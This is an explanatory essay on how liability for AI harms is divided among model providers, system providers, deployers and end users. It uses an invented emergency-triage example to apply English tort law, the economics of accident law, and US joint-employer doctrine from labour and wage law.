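# Allocating liability for AI harms across model providers, deployers and end users

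## Who makes, sells and uses an AI system, and what does being liable mean?

The law on liability for AI harms determines who must pay when an AI system injures someone. Typically one firm trains a model, a second builds a product on it, a third organisation puts the product into use, and an employee or a member of the public operates it. Researchers call this sequence the AI value chain, or supply chain, and the legal difficulty is dividing responsibility along it. Courts have decided few cases so far. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), written for the industry-led UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing law would apply. Courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, but this statement does not bind any court.

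### A triage assistant and the people around it

Suppose that M, a model provider, trains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, and licenses it to a software firm, S. S is the system provider. It builds an emergency triage assistant on the model and sells it under its own name. A clinic, C, buys the assistant. C is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. A nurse at C is the end user. She types in a patient's symptoms, and the assistant suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. One evening it ranks a man with a developing heart attack as non-urgent. The nurse accepts the ranking, and the man waits for hours and is left with lasting damage and €500,000 in lost earnings and care costs. The man, who never used the software, is the affected person.

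The example is invented, but *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) sketches a very similar chain, in which the maker of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer buys a voice recognition model from another company, builds it into the tool, and supplies the result to a hospital. Lawyers and doctors already worry that AI triage systems could misjudge the severity of a case without the attending doctor's knowledge, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

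| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, model provider | How it trained the model and where the model tends to fail; little about emergency rooms | The model, its updates, the terms of use | Fees from S and many other customers |
| S, system provider | How the assistant works and how it did in S's own tests | The instructions, data and screens around the model; sometimes the model too, by further training | Subscriptions from clinics |
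| C, deployer | Its patients, staffing and procedures | Whether to buy the assistant, and how much checking staff must do | Payment for care, and savings in staff time |
| Nurse, end user | The patient in front of her | Whether to accept one ranking | A wage |
| Patient, affected person | His symptoms | Almost nothing | Nothing; he bears the loss |

S is in an awkward place. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that firms in the middle of the chain are often smaller and less technically capable than the firm that trained the model, yet they are the ones who adapt it to the setting where harm occurs. (Names for the roles vary. Reed and colleagues call a firm like S the "deployer" and an organisation like C the "user", while the EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, gives the word "deployer" to C.)

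Real chains are often longer than this one. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) adds cloud and chip companies, suppliers of training data, and intermediaries that label data, retrain models or monitor them. Chains can also be much shorter. A laboratory that trains a model and runs its own public chatbot on it is both model provider and system provider, and the customer may be a private person at home, with no clinic in between. Google also fills both roles when it puts AI summaries above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court ruled Google liable for those summaries, which the court called "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A firm may even fill every professional role. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda,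 2022) describes a warehouse company that builds its own system for handing out tasks and uses it to manage its staff.

### Online access and downloaded weights

What M can do after the sale depends largely on how S gets access to the model. In one arrangement, the model stays on computers that M controls, and S reaches it through an application programming interface (API), an online connection through which S's software sends text and receives the model's answer. M can then correct the model, limit what customers do with it, or cut S off. It can also change the model while S's product is in use. S sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Engler and Renda, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, recommended that the Act discourage this arrangement for high-risk uses because, they argued, it leads firms to sell systems "they cannot fully observe, let alone control".

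In the other arrangement, M publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. S downloads them and runs a copy on its own machines. S can test that exact version, keep it unchanged, or train it further on hospital records. M usually cannot see any of this and cannot recall the copy if someone finds a flaw. The copy may also be used in a country whose rules on training and use differ from those in M's country.

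Brown advises policymakers to consider how a developer released a model when they assign responsibility. This seems reasonable, because a duty to watch for trouble and fix it makes sense for a firm that still runs the model, but much less for one that posted a file two years ago. The distinction doesn't apply to a flaw that was already in the weights at release, because M put it there either way.

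### What it means to be liable

The patient is interested in civil liability, the obligation to compensate someone for a loss. A regulatory duty is an obligation towards the public, such as the AI Act's duties to test and document certain systems, and a firm that breaches it faces a fine. If S skipped a required test, a regulator could fine S even if no patient was harmed, and the fine would go to the state rather than to an injured patient. S might also meet every regulatory requirement and still owe the patient €500,000. In practice the two are often linked, because a lawyer for the patient would use the missing test as evidence of carelessness.

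Hospitals also work under other kinds of accountability, none of which compensates the patient. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability and regulatory oversight from professional accountability and institutional governance. For the nurse, professional accountability might mean answering to the body that licenses her. Institutional governance covers things like who at C is responsible for checking the assistant's performance. Agyei calls the gaps in all this an "accountability vacuum" but cautions that the law is not absent.

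Negligence, the most general ground for civil liability, means that a party owed someone a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. C might be negligent if it gave nurses the assistant without training them, and S if it never tested the assistant on heart patients. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that advised Lavy and colleagues, writes in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that under English law, careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not, at least for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. M's defence would presumably be weaker if S had told M from the start what S was building.

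Foreseeability can also count against S. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) repeats the English statement's example of software that reads scans. The software's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, be hard for human radiologists to detect, and cause harm. A nurse looking at a ranking on a screen is not obviously better placed to detect errors than a radiologist looking at a scan.

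Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so S could not avoid it by showing that it had been careful. Under strict product liability, the patient would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused his injury. Much also depends on what the statute counts as a product. Whittaker writes that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently applies to AI only inside something tangible, such as a robot. Software like S's would therefore probably fall outside it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review the point.

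Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that somebody else committed. If the nurse was careless in accepting the ranking, C is liable as her employer, even if C's managers did nothing wrong. Nobody is vicariously liable for the assistant, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. C may still be liable in its own right, because some duties cannot be passed to anyone else. Whittaker gives the example of a hospital trust in the UK's National Health Service, which cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming a third-party developer for a defect in an AI tool.

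When more than one party is liable for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the injured person recover the whole sum from any of them. If a court finds M, S and C all liable and sets their shares at 20, 50 and 30 per cent, the patient can still collect the full €500,000 from C alone. C then has a right of recourse, meaning it can recover €100,000 from M and €250,000 from S. Joint and several liability matters most when one of the parties cannot pay. If S is bankrupt, the patient still gets his €500,000, but C can recover only M's €100,000 and bears the remaining €400,000 unless the court divides S's share between C and M. If each party owed only its own share, C would pay €150,000 and M €100,000, and the patient would not recover the other €250,000.

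An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's loss. If C had promised to indemnify S for claims arising from use of the assistant, S could recover its €250,000 from C, and the patient's rights would be unchanged. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a liability framework in which the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses.

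### Why the division is difficult

M's model may be poor at recognising heart attacks without chest pain. S may have written instructions that cut long notes short, so that the model never received the crucial sentence. C may have put one nurse on a shift that needed three on the evening of the accident. Any one of these failings could have caused the accident, as could a combination of failings that would have been harmless alone.

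M knows most about the model and C knows most about its use, but neither can easily combine that knowledge. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation at C's end of the chain may not know about a risk. Firms further up the chain may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Those firms may not know about it either. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appear only when somebody uses the finished system. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK government made a related complaint in 2024 that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks they cannot fully understand or reduce, because those risks come from further up the chain.

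The patient knows less than any of them. He has met the nurse and seen the clinic, but may never have heard of M. A record of the assistant's answer might not tell him much either. Hopkins and colleagues point out that many different inputs can lead a model to the same output, which makes it hard to trace an answer to its source. English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. They have some room to relax that test, and may accept that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage, but the patient still has to produce some evidence.

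Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that dividing liability among the parties is a bigger problem than the number of parties. US product liability law has long let an injured person hold everyone in the chain of sale liable, and courts decide afterwards who pays. Under its rule for parts, a supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it badly. A court can apply that rule to a brake in a car because the brake remains a distinct part. Once S has trained M's model further, nobody can cleanly separate M's contribution from S's, which makes litigation longer and more expensive.

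Whether M should be in the case at all is also debatable. Wang and colleagues argue against exempting upstream firms like M. The case for an exemption is that these firms cannot foresee most uses of what they make, and that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues reply that a model provider, unlike a telephone maker, often keeps access to the core of its product after selling it, and that the few firms able to train the largest models have great influence over everyone who builds on them. The second argument seems to me too broad because it could cover any large supplier, whereas the first applies only to firms that can still act on the risk.

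In health care, the parties already disagree about who should be liable. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He says the care provider is the liable party in most US states today. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association wants legislation to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. The device makers' trade group has urged the FDA not to add monitoring burdens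 disproportionate to a product's risk. Each party can point to knowledge or control that it lacks and another party has.

A version of this problem arose earlier in labour law and franchise law. In labour law, the question is when a company that contracts out its cleaning or warehouse work is liable for how the contractor treats the workers. In franchise law, it is when a restaurant brand is liable for an injury in an outlet that somebody else owns. In both fields, one firm shapes another's work through manuals, software, inspections or the threat of ending the contract, and can usually produce a document that names the other firm as responsible. M's relation to S is similar, because M fixes much of how the assistant behaves, sets terms for its use, and can often withdraw the model. Franchising is the closer comparison because the franchisor sells a licence and collects fees, as M does, whereas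 in labour cases the dominant firm buys work from the smaller one. Courts in both fields have had to decide which kinds of control count, and whether a right to control is enough if the firm never uses it.

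## Why does it matter who pays for the harm?

The patient needs €500,000, and it makes little difference to him whether M or C pays it. But it may matter to later patients, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The way the law divides liability can therefore change how many accidents happen. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the economic theory built on this observation, much of it Shavell's own work.

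When two parties can each take precautions, the aim in this theory is to make the following sum as small as possible:

total cost = x + y + p(x, y) × h

Here x and y are what the two parties spend on precautions, h is the size of the loss, and p(x, y) is the probability of an accident given that spending. A precaution is worth taking if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs, whoever pays for it.

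### Two precautions in the triage example

This example uses invented figures and leaves S out for now, so M supplies the assistant to C directly. M can test the model on emergency cases, which costs €2,200 a year for this clinic. C can have its staff review the assistant's rankings, which costs €1,600 a year.

| Precautions | Yearly risk of the accident | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
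|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | €10,000 | €0 | €10,000 |
| M tests | 1.2% | €6,000 | €2,200 | €8,200 |
| C reviews | 1.4% | €7,000 | €1,600 | €8,600 |
| Both | 0.8% | €4,000 | €3,800 | €7,800 |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested early on looking for the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff used this idea in a test for strict liability in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They preferred their test to the Learned Hand test, under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Shavell points out that looking for a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, so a second precaution would be wasted. That assumption does not hold for M and C. C's review is the cheaper precaution, but the total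 is lower if M acts alone than if C does, and it is lowest if both act.

### What M and C do under different rules

Assume that both firms know these figures, that each looks only at its own costs, and that they make no deal with each other.

Suppose first that each firm pays half of any loss. Testing costs M €2,200 and lowers the expected loss by €4,000, but M keeps only half of that benefit, €2,000, so it doesn't test. C would spend €1,600 to save itself €1,500, so it doesn't review. The total stays at €10,000. No other split would make both firms act, because M would have to bear at least 73 per cent of the loss and C at least 80 per cent, which add up to more than 100. Joint and several liability doesn't help either, because each firm still bears only its own share after recourse.

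If M is liable for everything, it tests and C does nothing. Testing costs M €2,200 and leaves an expected €6,000 in harm, which together are less than the €10,000 M would expect to pay without testing. If C is liable for everything, it reviews and M does nothing.

A rule that bases liability on carelessness can do better. Suppose due care means testing for M and reviewing for C. Under the rule, a firm that took due care pays nothing, and a firm that alone fell short pays the whole loss. If C reviews, M can either spend €2,200 on tests or face an expected bill of €7,000. If M tests, C can either spend €1,600 on review or face an expected bill of €6,000. Both therefore take due care, and the total falls to €7,800. Shavell explains that this works when fixed shares don't because each firm faces the entire loss if it falls short while the other takes due care.

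The patient may not like this rule, because he gets nothing if an accident happens even though everyone was careful. The rule also makes the assistant look cheaper than it is. If it saves C €6,000 a year in staff time, M and C will go ahead, because their precautions cost only €3,800, even though harm to patients brings the total to €7,800. Strict liability avoids this because somebody other than the patient pays for the remaining accidents.

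The two can be combined. Shavell discusses strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which an injurer pays unless the victim was careless. Adapted to two firms, this rule would make M pay for every accident unless C had skipped its review, in which case C would pay. C would review to avoid paying, and M would then test, because €2,200 plus €4,000 is less than €7,000.

| Rule | Who takes precautions | Total cost | Does the patient get paid? |
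|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Neither | €10,000 | Yes |
| M pays everything | M | €8,200 | Yes |
| C pays everything | C | €8,600 | Yes |
| Only careless firms pay | Both | €7,800 | Not if both were careful |
| C pays if it skipped its review, otherwise M pays | Both | €7,800 | Yes |

### What a court would have to know

The last two rules require a court to decide what due care is, and nobody has figures like these for a new triage assistant. Once M tests, C's reviews cost €1,600 and lower the risk from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent, which saves €2,000. If they lowered it only to 0.9 per cent, they would save €1,500 and would not be worth doing. A court would need accident records from tens of thousands of clinic-years to tell which figure is right. It could count wrong rankings instead, which are presumably much more common than injuries, but it would have to guess how many of them lead to harm.

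In Shavell's analysis, if a court sets the standard of care too low, firms do just enough to meet it. If the standard is somewhat too high, they still meet it, which wastes money. M would meet a standard costing it up to €6,200 a year, because it would spend the same amount if it ran only the worthwhile tests and paid for the accidents. It would ignore a standard that cost more. Firms that can't predict the standard tend to take too much care. Under plain strict liability, the court needs to know only the size of the loss.

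Courts can also judge only the precautions they can observe. M can produce test reports and C can produce a staff rota, but neither shows how carefully a nurse read each ranking.

Requiring proof of causation can make the due-care rule ineffective. Suppose C reviews but M skips its tests, so that the risk is 1.4 per cent instead of 0.8. After an accident, the chance that testing would have prevented it is 0.6 divided by 1.4, or about 43 per cent. If the patient has to show that M's carelessness more likely than not caused the accident, he loses, and M, knowing this, skips the tests and saves the €2,200 they cost. C could escape liability for skipping its review in the same way, because the chance that the review would have prevented the accident is 33 per cent. Shavell describes an alternative called proportional liability, under which a party pays a share of the loss equal to the probability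 that it was the cause. M would then pay 43 per cent of €500,000 after each accident, an average of €3,000 a year, which is enough to make testing worthwhile. The court would still need to know the probabilities.

### Could M and C settle it between themselves?

In theory, a bad liability rule need not lead to a bad result. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose adding a third animal to the herd would do $3 of extra damage. If the rancher is liable, he pays the $3. If he isn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to get rid of the animal, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, the animal costs him $3, so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law affects only which of the two is richer.

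M and C could make a similar deal. If M is liable for everything and already tests, C's reviews would save M €2,000 a year and cost C €1,600. M could pay C €1,800 to do them, and both would gain. If C is liable, it could pay M to test. Either way, the total would fall to €7,800.

Coase's result depends on bargaining being free, which he called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When bargaining is costly, the initial allocation of liability matters, because a bad one may never get corrected. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, writes that Coase did not consider this result his central insight and used it mainly to show what was wrong with the prevailing theory.

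The gain from M's deal with C is only €400 a year, which has to cover the cost of negotiating and checking. With S back in the chain, M may have no contract with C. The patient can't take part because he doesn't know in advance that he will need the clinic. The firms can also use contracts for purposes other than paying for care, such as shifting the loss onto whichever firm has less bargaining power.

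### A model of liability for hallucinations

C would find it hard to check how much M has really spent on making its model accurate. This is the central difficulty in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), a theoretical study of who should pay when an AI system produces a plausible falsehood and a professional acts on it.

In their model, a professional chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In the triage example, the safe action is sending a patient straight to a doctor and the risky one is letting him wait. The risky action is worth V to her, but circumstances are bad with probability q. In that case, the action does a third party harm H, which is larger than V, and she loses d in reputation. An AI system advises her. Its advice rests on sound information and is correct with probability ρ, and otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. She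 can check the advice at a cost k, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. Everybody knows the technology's baseline accuracy, ρ₀, but only the AI firm knows how much it has spent on improving it.

If the professional is liable, she makes the right decisions about when to check and when to take the risk, given how accurate the system is. But the AI firm spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for accidents and its customers won't pay for improvements they can't see.

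If the AI firm is liable, it invests, but less than would be ideal, and the professional makes worse decisions. She may check too little and take too many risks because someone else will pay for the harm. If she cares a lot about her reputation, she may instead check too much. She may also avoid the system altogether because she knows that without liability she wouldn't check it and would be embarrassed if it went wrong.

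Which rule is better depends largely on baseline accuracy, the share of advice that is reliable before the AI firm invests anything. Making the professional liable can be better only if it leads her to check the advice, which happens in a middle range of accuracy. Above some level, making the firm liable is always better. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers (V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 30 per cent, and checks that catch 80 per cent of hallucinations), which put that level at about 65 per cent. A liable professional would still check at that point, but the firm's investment is worth more than her checks.

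If professionals get better at catching hallucinations, the AI firm may rely on them and build a less accurate system than would be best. Sharing the loss is a compromise, as it was for M and C, because making the professional bear more of the loss improves her decisions but reduces the firm's investment.

De Chiara and colleagues also study a rule close to the last one in the table above, under which the AI firm pays if the professional checked and she pays if she didn't. This rule weakens the case for making her alone liable, but it leads her to check too much, because checking also frees her from liability. When the system becomes so accurate that she stops checking anyway, the AI firm is no longer liable and stops investing. The rule worked better for M and C because reviews were always worthwhile there. In practice, a duty to check would need to end once checking was no longer worthwhile,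 and she would need to be able to prove that she had checked.

The finding with the clearest practical use may be that, if everyone could see how accurate the system was, making the professional liable would give the best result on both sides, because she would pay more for a better system. Published independent tests could therefore serve some of the same purpose as liability.

The model is not based on data, and it includes only one AI firm and one user, with no intermediary like S. It leaves out contracts in which payments depend on whether harm occurs. It also assumes that both parties can pay in full, and De Chiara and colleagues say the best allocation would change if either could not.

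### When C has only €200,000

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when the party responsible for a harm can't pay for all of it. A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose C is liable for everything but has assets of only €200,000. Without reviews, it expects to pay 2 per cent of €200,000, or €4,000 a year. Reviews would cost €1,600 and lower this by only €1,200, to €2,800, so C stops reviewing. The total goes back up to €10,000, and the patient recovers at most €200,000. C would need assets of about €267,000 before full liability gave it a reason to review.

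Even if M and C could bargain freely, they would have no financial reason to take precautions. With C alone liable, the two firms together expect to pay €4,000 if they do nothing, and every combination of precautions would cost them more. The patient bears the rest of the loss, and he isn't part of the bargain. A firm in M's position would therefore have a motive to leave liability with a partner or subsidiary that has few assets.

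The due-care rule is less affected by C's limited assets. If M tests and C skips its review, C expects to lose 1.2 per cent of its €200,000 in assets, or €2,400. Reviewing costs €1,600 and frees C from liability, so C reviews. It would still do so with assets of only about €133,000. This agrees with Shavell's general result that limited assets weaken strict liability more than negligence. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the order can reverse when precautions cost money rather than effort, because a judgment could have taken the money spent on care anyway. This lowers the effective cost of C's review by only about €22 a year, too little to change the answer.

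Insurance would make the full €500,000 available, but C has little reason to buy it. A fair premium without reviews would be €10,000, while C expects to lose only €4,000 uninsured, so three-fifths of the premium would cover losses that C would never have paid. A government could make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both can improve decisions but may shut out parties with few assets who ought to take part. Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can observe care. An insurer that could verify C's reviews would charge €7,000 with them and €10,000 without, and C would review because the €3,000 saving exceeds the €1,600 cost of reviews. If the insurer can't verify them, the premium is the same either way, and C saves €1,600 by skipping them.

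### When should one firm answer for another?

Vicarious liability is another remedy. Shavell gives two main reasons why it can improve care. The party that causes the harm may know less about the risk than the party held vicariously liable, as when an employer knows how dangerous a chemical is and the worker doesn't. It may also be unable to pay for the harm. Both reasons apply to the nurse, who depends on C for her training and couldn't pay €500,000 from her wages. The party held vicariously liable also needs some way to affect the risk, such as giving instructions, supplying safer equipment, or refusing money or a service that the activity needs.

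Suppose the law makes M answer for C's accidents as well, and M can recover from C only the €200,000 that C has. M is left with €300,000 of each loss. It now tests even if C never reviews, because testing saves it €2,400 for €2,200. Once M tests, C's reviews would save M €1,200 a year and C €800. C won't spend €1,600 for that on its own. But M can make reviews a condition of the licence and take €800 off the price, which leaves C no worse off and M €400 better off. The total returns to €7,800. (An earlier model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which De Chiara and colleagues discuss, points the same way: it may be desirable for manufacturers to pay whatever their users can't.)

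M has to be able to tell whether the reviews happen. If M runs the model on its own computers and C's staff confirm each ranking through the same software, M could check the records. If C runs a downloaded copy, M would be giving up €800 for a promise it can't check, so it would probably only test. The total would then be €8,200, which is still better than €10,000.

Vicarious liability also has drawbacks. It adds a defendant to the lawsuit, and Shavell cites older estimates that the US liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. He thinks it would hardly be worthwhile to make homeowners liable for accidents caused by delivery trucks on the way to their homes, because homeowners could do so little to prevent those accidents. A firm that expects to pay for its partner's accidents will also charge the partner for the risk, which leaves the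 partner with even less money to lose.

The calculation for M treated its influence over C as fixed, but M can partly choose how much influence to have. If M is liable only when it controls how C works, it may be cheaper for M to drop the review condition and stop checking the records than to pay for accidents. M would benefit from doing this under a legal test that counts only the control a firm actually exercises. If the test also counts control that M has a right to exercise, M would have to give up that right too to avoid liability, and would lose some of its power to protect its product and reputation.

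## When does labour law hold a second firm responsible as a joint employer?

Disputes over wages or unions can arise when a firm uses workers hired by a contractor or staffing agency. If the firm has enough control over those workers, the law treats it as a joint employer alongside the contractor or agency. US regulators and courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether a right of control should count if the firm hasn't used it.

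Both the test for joint employment and its consequences depend on the statute. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right to form a union. Courts applying it use the common-law test of employment, based on the right to control how someone works, and a joint employer may have to bargain with the workers' union. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets the minimum wage and overtime pay. Courts applying it use a broader test of "economic reality", and joint employers are jointly and severally liable for any unpaid wages.

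### The recycling plant in Browning-Ferris

The National Labor Relations Board, which applies the 1935 act, generally required from the 1980s that a second firm have direct and immediate control over workers to count as a joint employer. It dropped that requirement in 2015 in a case about a recycling plant.

Browning-Ferris ran the plant in Milpitas, California, with about 60 of its own employees and about 240 workers from a staffing agency called Leadpoint, who mostly sorted waste and cleaned machinery. The companies' contract named Leadpoint as the agency workers' only employer. Leadpoint recruited and paid them and had its own supervisors on site. The Teamsters union wanted to represent the 240 workers and argued that Browning-Ferris was their employer too.

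Browning-Ferris had kept a good deal of power. It could turn away any worker without giving a reason, and Leadpoint needed its permission to pay anyone more than Browning-Ferris paid its own staff for similar work. Browning-Ferris also set the shift times, decided when the plant ran overtime, and controlled conveyor belt speed. Its managers sometimes gave the workers instructions, often through Leadpoint's supervisors.

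The Board found, by three votes to two, that Browning-Ferris was a joint employer. The majority relied on the belt speed, the limit on wages and the right to reject workers, among other facts. Leadpoint didn't control the belt, so it couldn't have negotiated a slower one. Some of Browning-Ferris's control was direct, as when its managers instructed workers themselves; some was indirect, exercised through Leadpoint's supervisors; and some was reserved, meaning the contract granted it whether or not Browning-Ferris used it. The majority held that all three kinds counted. The two dissenters warned that the new test could turn almost any business that buys services into an employer.

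In 2018, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the Board could consider reserved and indirect control. But it sent the case back because the Board hadn't separated indirect control over the workers' conditions from the ordinary terms of a contract between two companies. A client that specifies what it wants done, and by when, influences the contractor's workers without becoming their employer. The court did not decide whether reserved control alone would be enough. A later Board ruled for the company in 2020, and the court set that ruling aside in 2022.

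### The labour board's rule in 2026

In 2020, the National Labor Relations Board replaced the Browning-Ferris test with a much narrower rule, the text of which appears in its *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026). A firm must "possess and exercise" substantial direct and immediate control over at least one of eight matters: wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision or direction. Control is substantial only if it has a regular or continuous effect. Indirect control and unused contractual rights can support other evidence of direct control but can't establish joint employment by themselves.

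The rule includes examples that would have helped Browning-Ferris. A firm doesn't control discharge by refusing to let a contractor's employee keep working under the contract, and it doesn't control hours by setting a plant's operating hours. Limited instructions about what work to do, when and where don't count as supervision if they don't cover how to do it. It's less clear whether the limit on wages would count as control, since Browning-Ferris restricted what Leadpoint could pay but didn't set each worker's rate. The union's best remaining evidence would probably be the belt speed and any regular instructions from Browning-Ferris's managers.

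In 2023 the Board, by then with a Democratic majority, issued a rule under which reserved or indirect control over one essential condition of employment would have been enough to make a firm a joint employer. It never took effect. James and Blakely (2026), in *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*, report that a federal judge in Texas struck it down as arbitrary in March 2024, along with the repeal of the 2020 rule. The Board formally restored the 2020 text in February 2026, which changed nothing in practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026). Board member David Prouty accepted that the court's order required this but wrote that he didn't think the 2020 test was right.

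The Service Employees International Union has challenged the 2020 rule in the D.C. Circuit. According to Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal's *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*, the union argues that a reserved right to control workers should be enough to make a firm a joint employer. The International Franchise Association (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups have filed a brief opposing the challenge. According to the Chamber, the brief argues that the rule is lawful and that the union should have started in a district court. The case was still pending in August 2026, and the 2020 rule appears to remain in force as of December.

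### Economic reality in wage law

The wage statute covers more relationships because it defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work". Those words come from state child-labour laws, which lawmakers wrote to reach businesses that used middlemen to hire children. The Department of Labor's *Joint Employer Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a proposed rule published in April, traces how courts have applied them since.

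In *Rutherford Food* (1947), a slaughterhouse's contract gave an experienced meat boner "complete control" over a crew of other boners. The Supreme Court still found that the slaughterhouse employed the crew. They worked on its premises with its equipment, its manager watched them closely, and they had no business organisation that could move as a unit to another slaughterhouse. In *Falk v. Brennan* (1973), the Court held that a company managing apartment buildings for their owners was an employer of the buildings' staff because it had substantial control over their work.

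The best-known list of factors comes from *Bonnette*, a 1983 decision of the appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit. Elderly and disabled people in California employed home care workers through a state welfare programme. The workers claimed that the state and its counties were their employers as well, and the court asked whether those public bodies

1. had the power to hire and fire the workers,
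2. supervised and controlled their schedules or conditions of employment,
3. determined the rate and method of pay, and
4. maintained employment records.

The court found that the counties had "complete economic control" over the relationship and were liable along with the care recipients. It didn't need to decide who could hire and fire, because the counties had considerable control over the rest of the relationship. It added that the factors were "not etched in stone".

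Other appeals courts have since adopted different tests. The First, Third and Fifth Circuits use these four factors or something close to them, though older cases leave some doubt about the Fifth. The Ninth Circuit itself now adds eight more. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, first uses the *Bonnette* factors to look for formal control. If it finds none, it looks for "functional control" using six factors drawn from *Rutherford Food*, such as whose premises and equipment the workers use, whether the contractor can take its business elsewhere, and whether the workers serve mainly one client. The Eleventh Circuit has an eight-factor test, and the Fourth has rejected *Bonnette* because it thinks the factors are too close to the common law that Congress meant to go beyond. A company with contractors in several states may therefore be a joint employer in one state but not another, even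 if it does the same thing in both.

The Department's position has changed too. Its 2020 rule, separate from the labour board's rule of the same year, required a firm to have actually exercised some control. A federal court in New York struck down most of that rule within months, and the Department repealed all of it in 2021. The 2026 proposal returns to four factors, slightly stricter than those in *Bonnette*. For example, the first factor is now whether the firm hires or fires the workers, rather than whether it has the power to. But reserved control is relevant to every factor, and actual exercise is no longer strictly necessary, although it counts for more than reserved control.

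It is hard to see when reserved control would decide a case under the proposal. In one of the Department's examples, an office park has a contractual right to supervise a cleaning company's staff but never uses it, and doesn't set their pay or individual schedules. The Department concludes that the office park isn't a joint employer.

Indirect control counts if the firm gives the direct employer mandatory directions. Requests and recommendations usually don't count, even if the employer follows them. In one of the Department's examples, a restaurant asks its cleaning contractor to dismiss two workers, and the contractor agrees to dismiss only one. The restaurant isn't a joint employer. In a second version, the contractor hires or dismisses whomever the restaurant asks it to, without question, and the restaurant also assigns the cleaners tasks throughout the day and records their hours. In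 that version, the restaurant is a joint employer.

Under the proposal, some contract terms do not affect how likely a firm is to be a joint employer, such as requirements to obey the law, meet health and safety standards, or maintain product or brand quality. The firm may also monitor and enforce these terms without increasing its risk of being found a joint employer.

The proposal would guide the Department's investigators but wouldn't bind courts. An employer that relied on it in good faith would still have a defence to wage claims, even if a court later rejected it. Public comments closed on 22 June 2026. In November the Department completed a related rule, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), but it does not appear to have completed the joint-employer rule by early December. Until it does, the courts' differing tests apply.

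### How much control should count?

Supporters of a narrow test want firms to know in advance whether they count as joint employers. The Department of Labor argues that judges designed the tests with eight or twelve factors for lawsuits, where courts apply them after months of evidence-gathering, and that a small business can't reliably apply them while negotiating a contract. A right in a standard contract may also be weak evidence of who runs the work. In a 1947 case about social security taxes, a contract clause gave a dance hall "complete control" over a band's musicians, but the Supreme Court declined to treat the hall as their employer.

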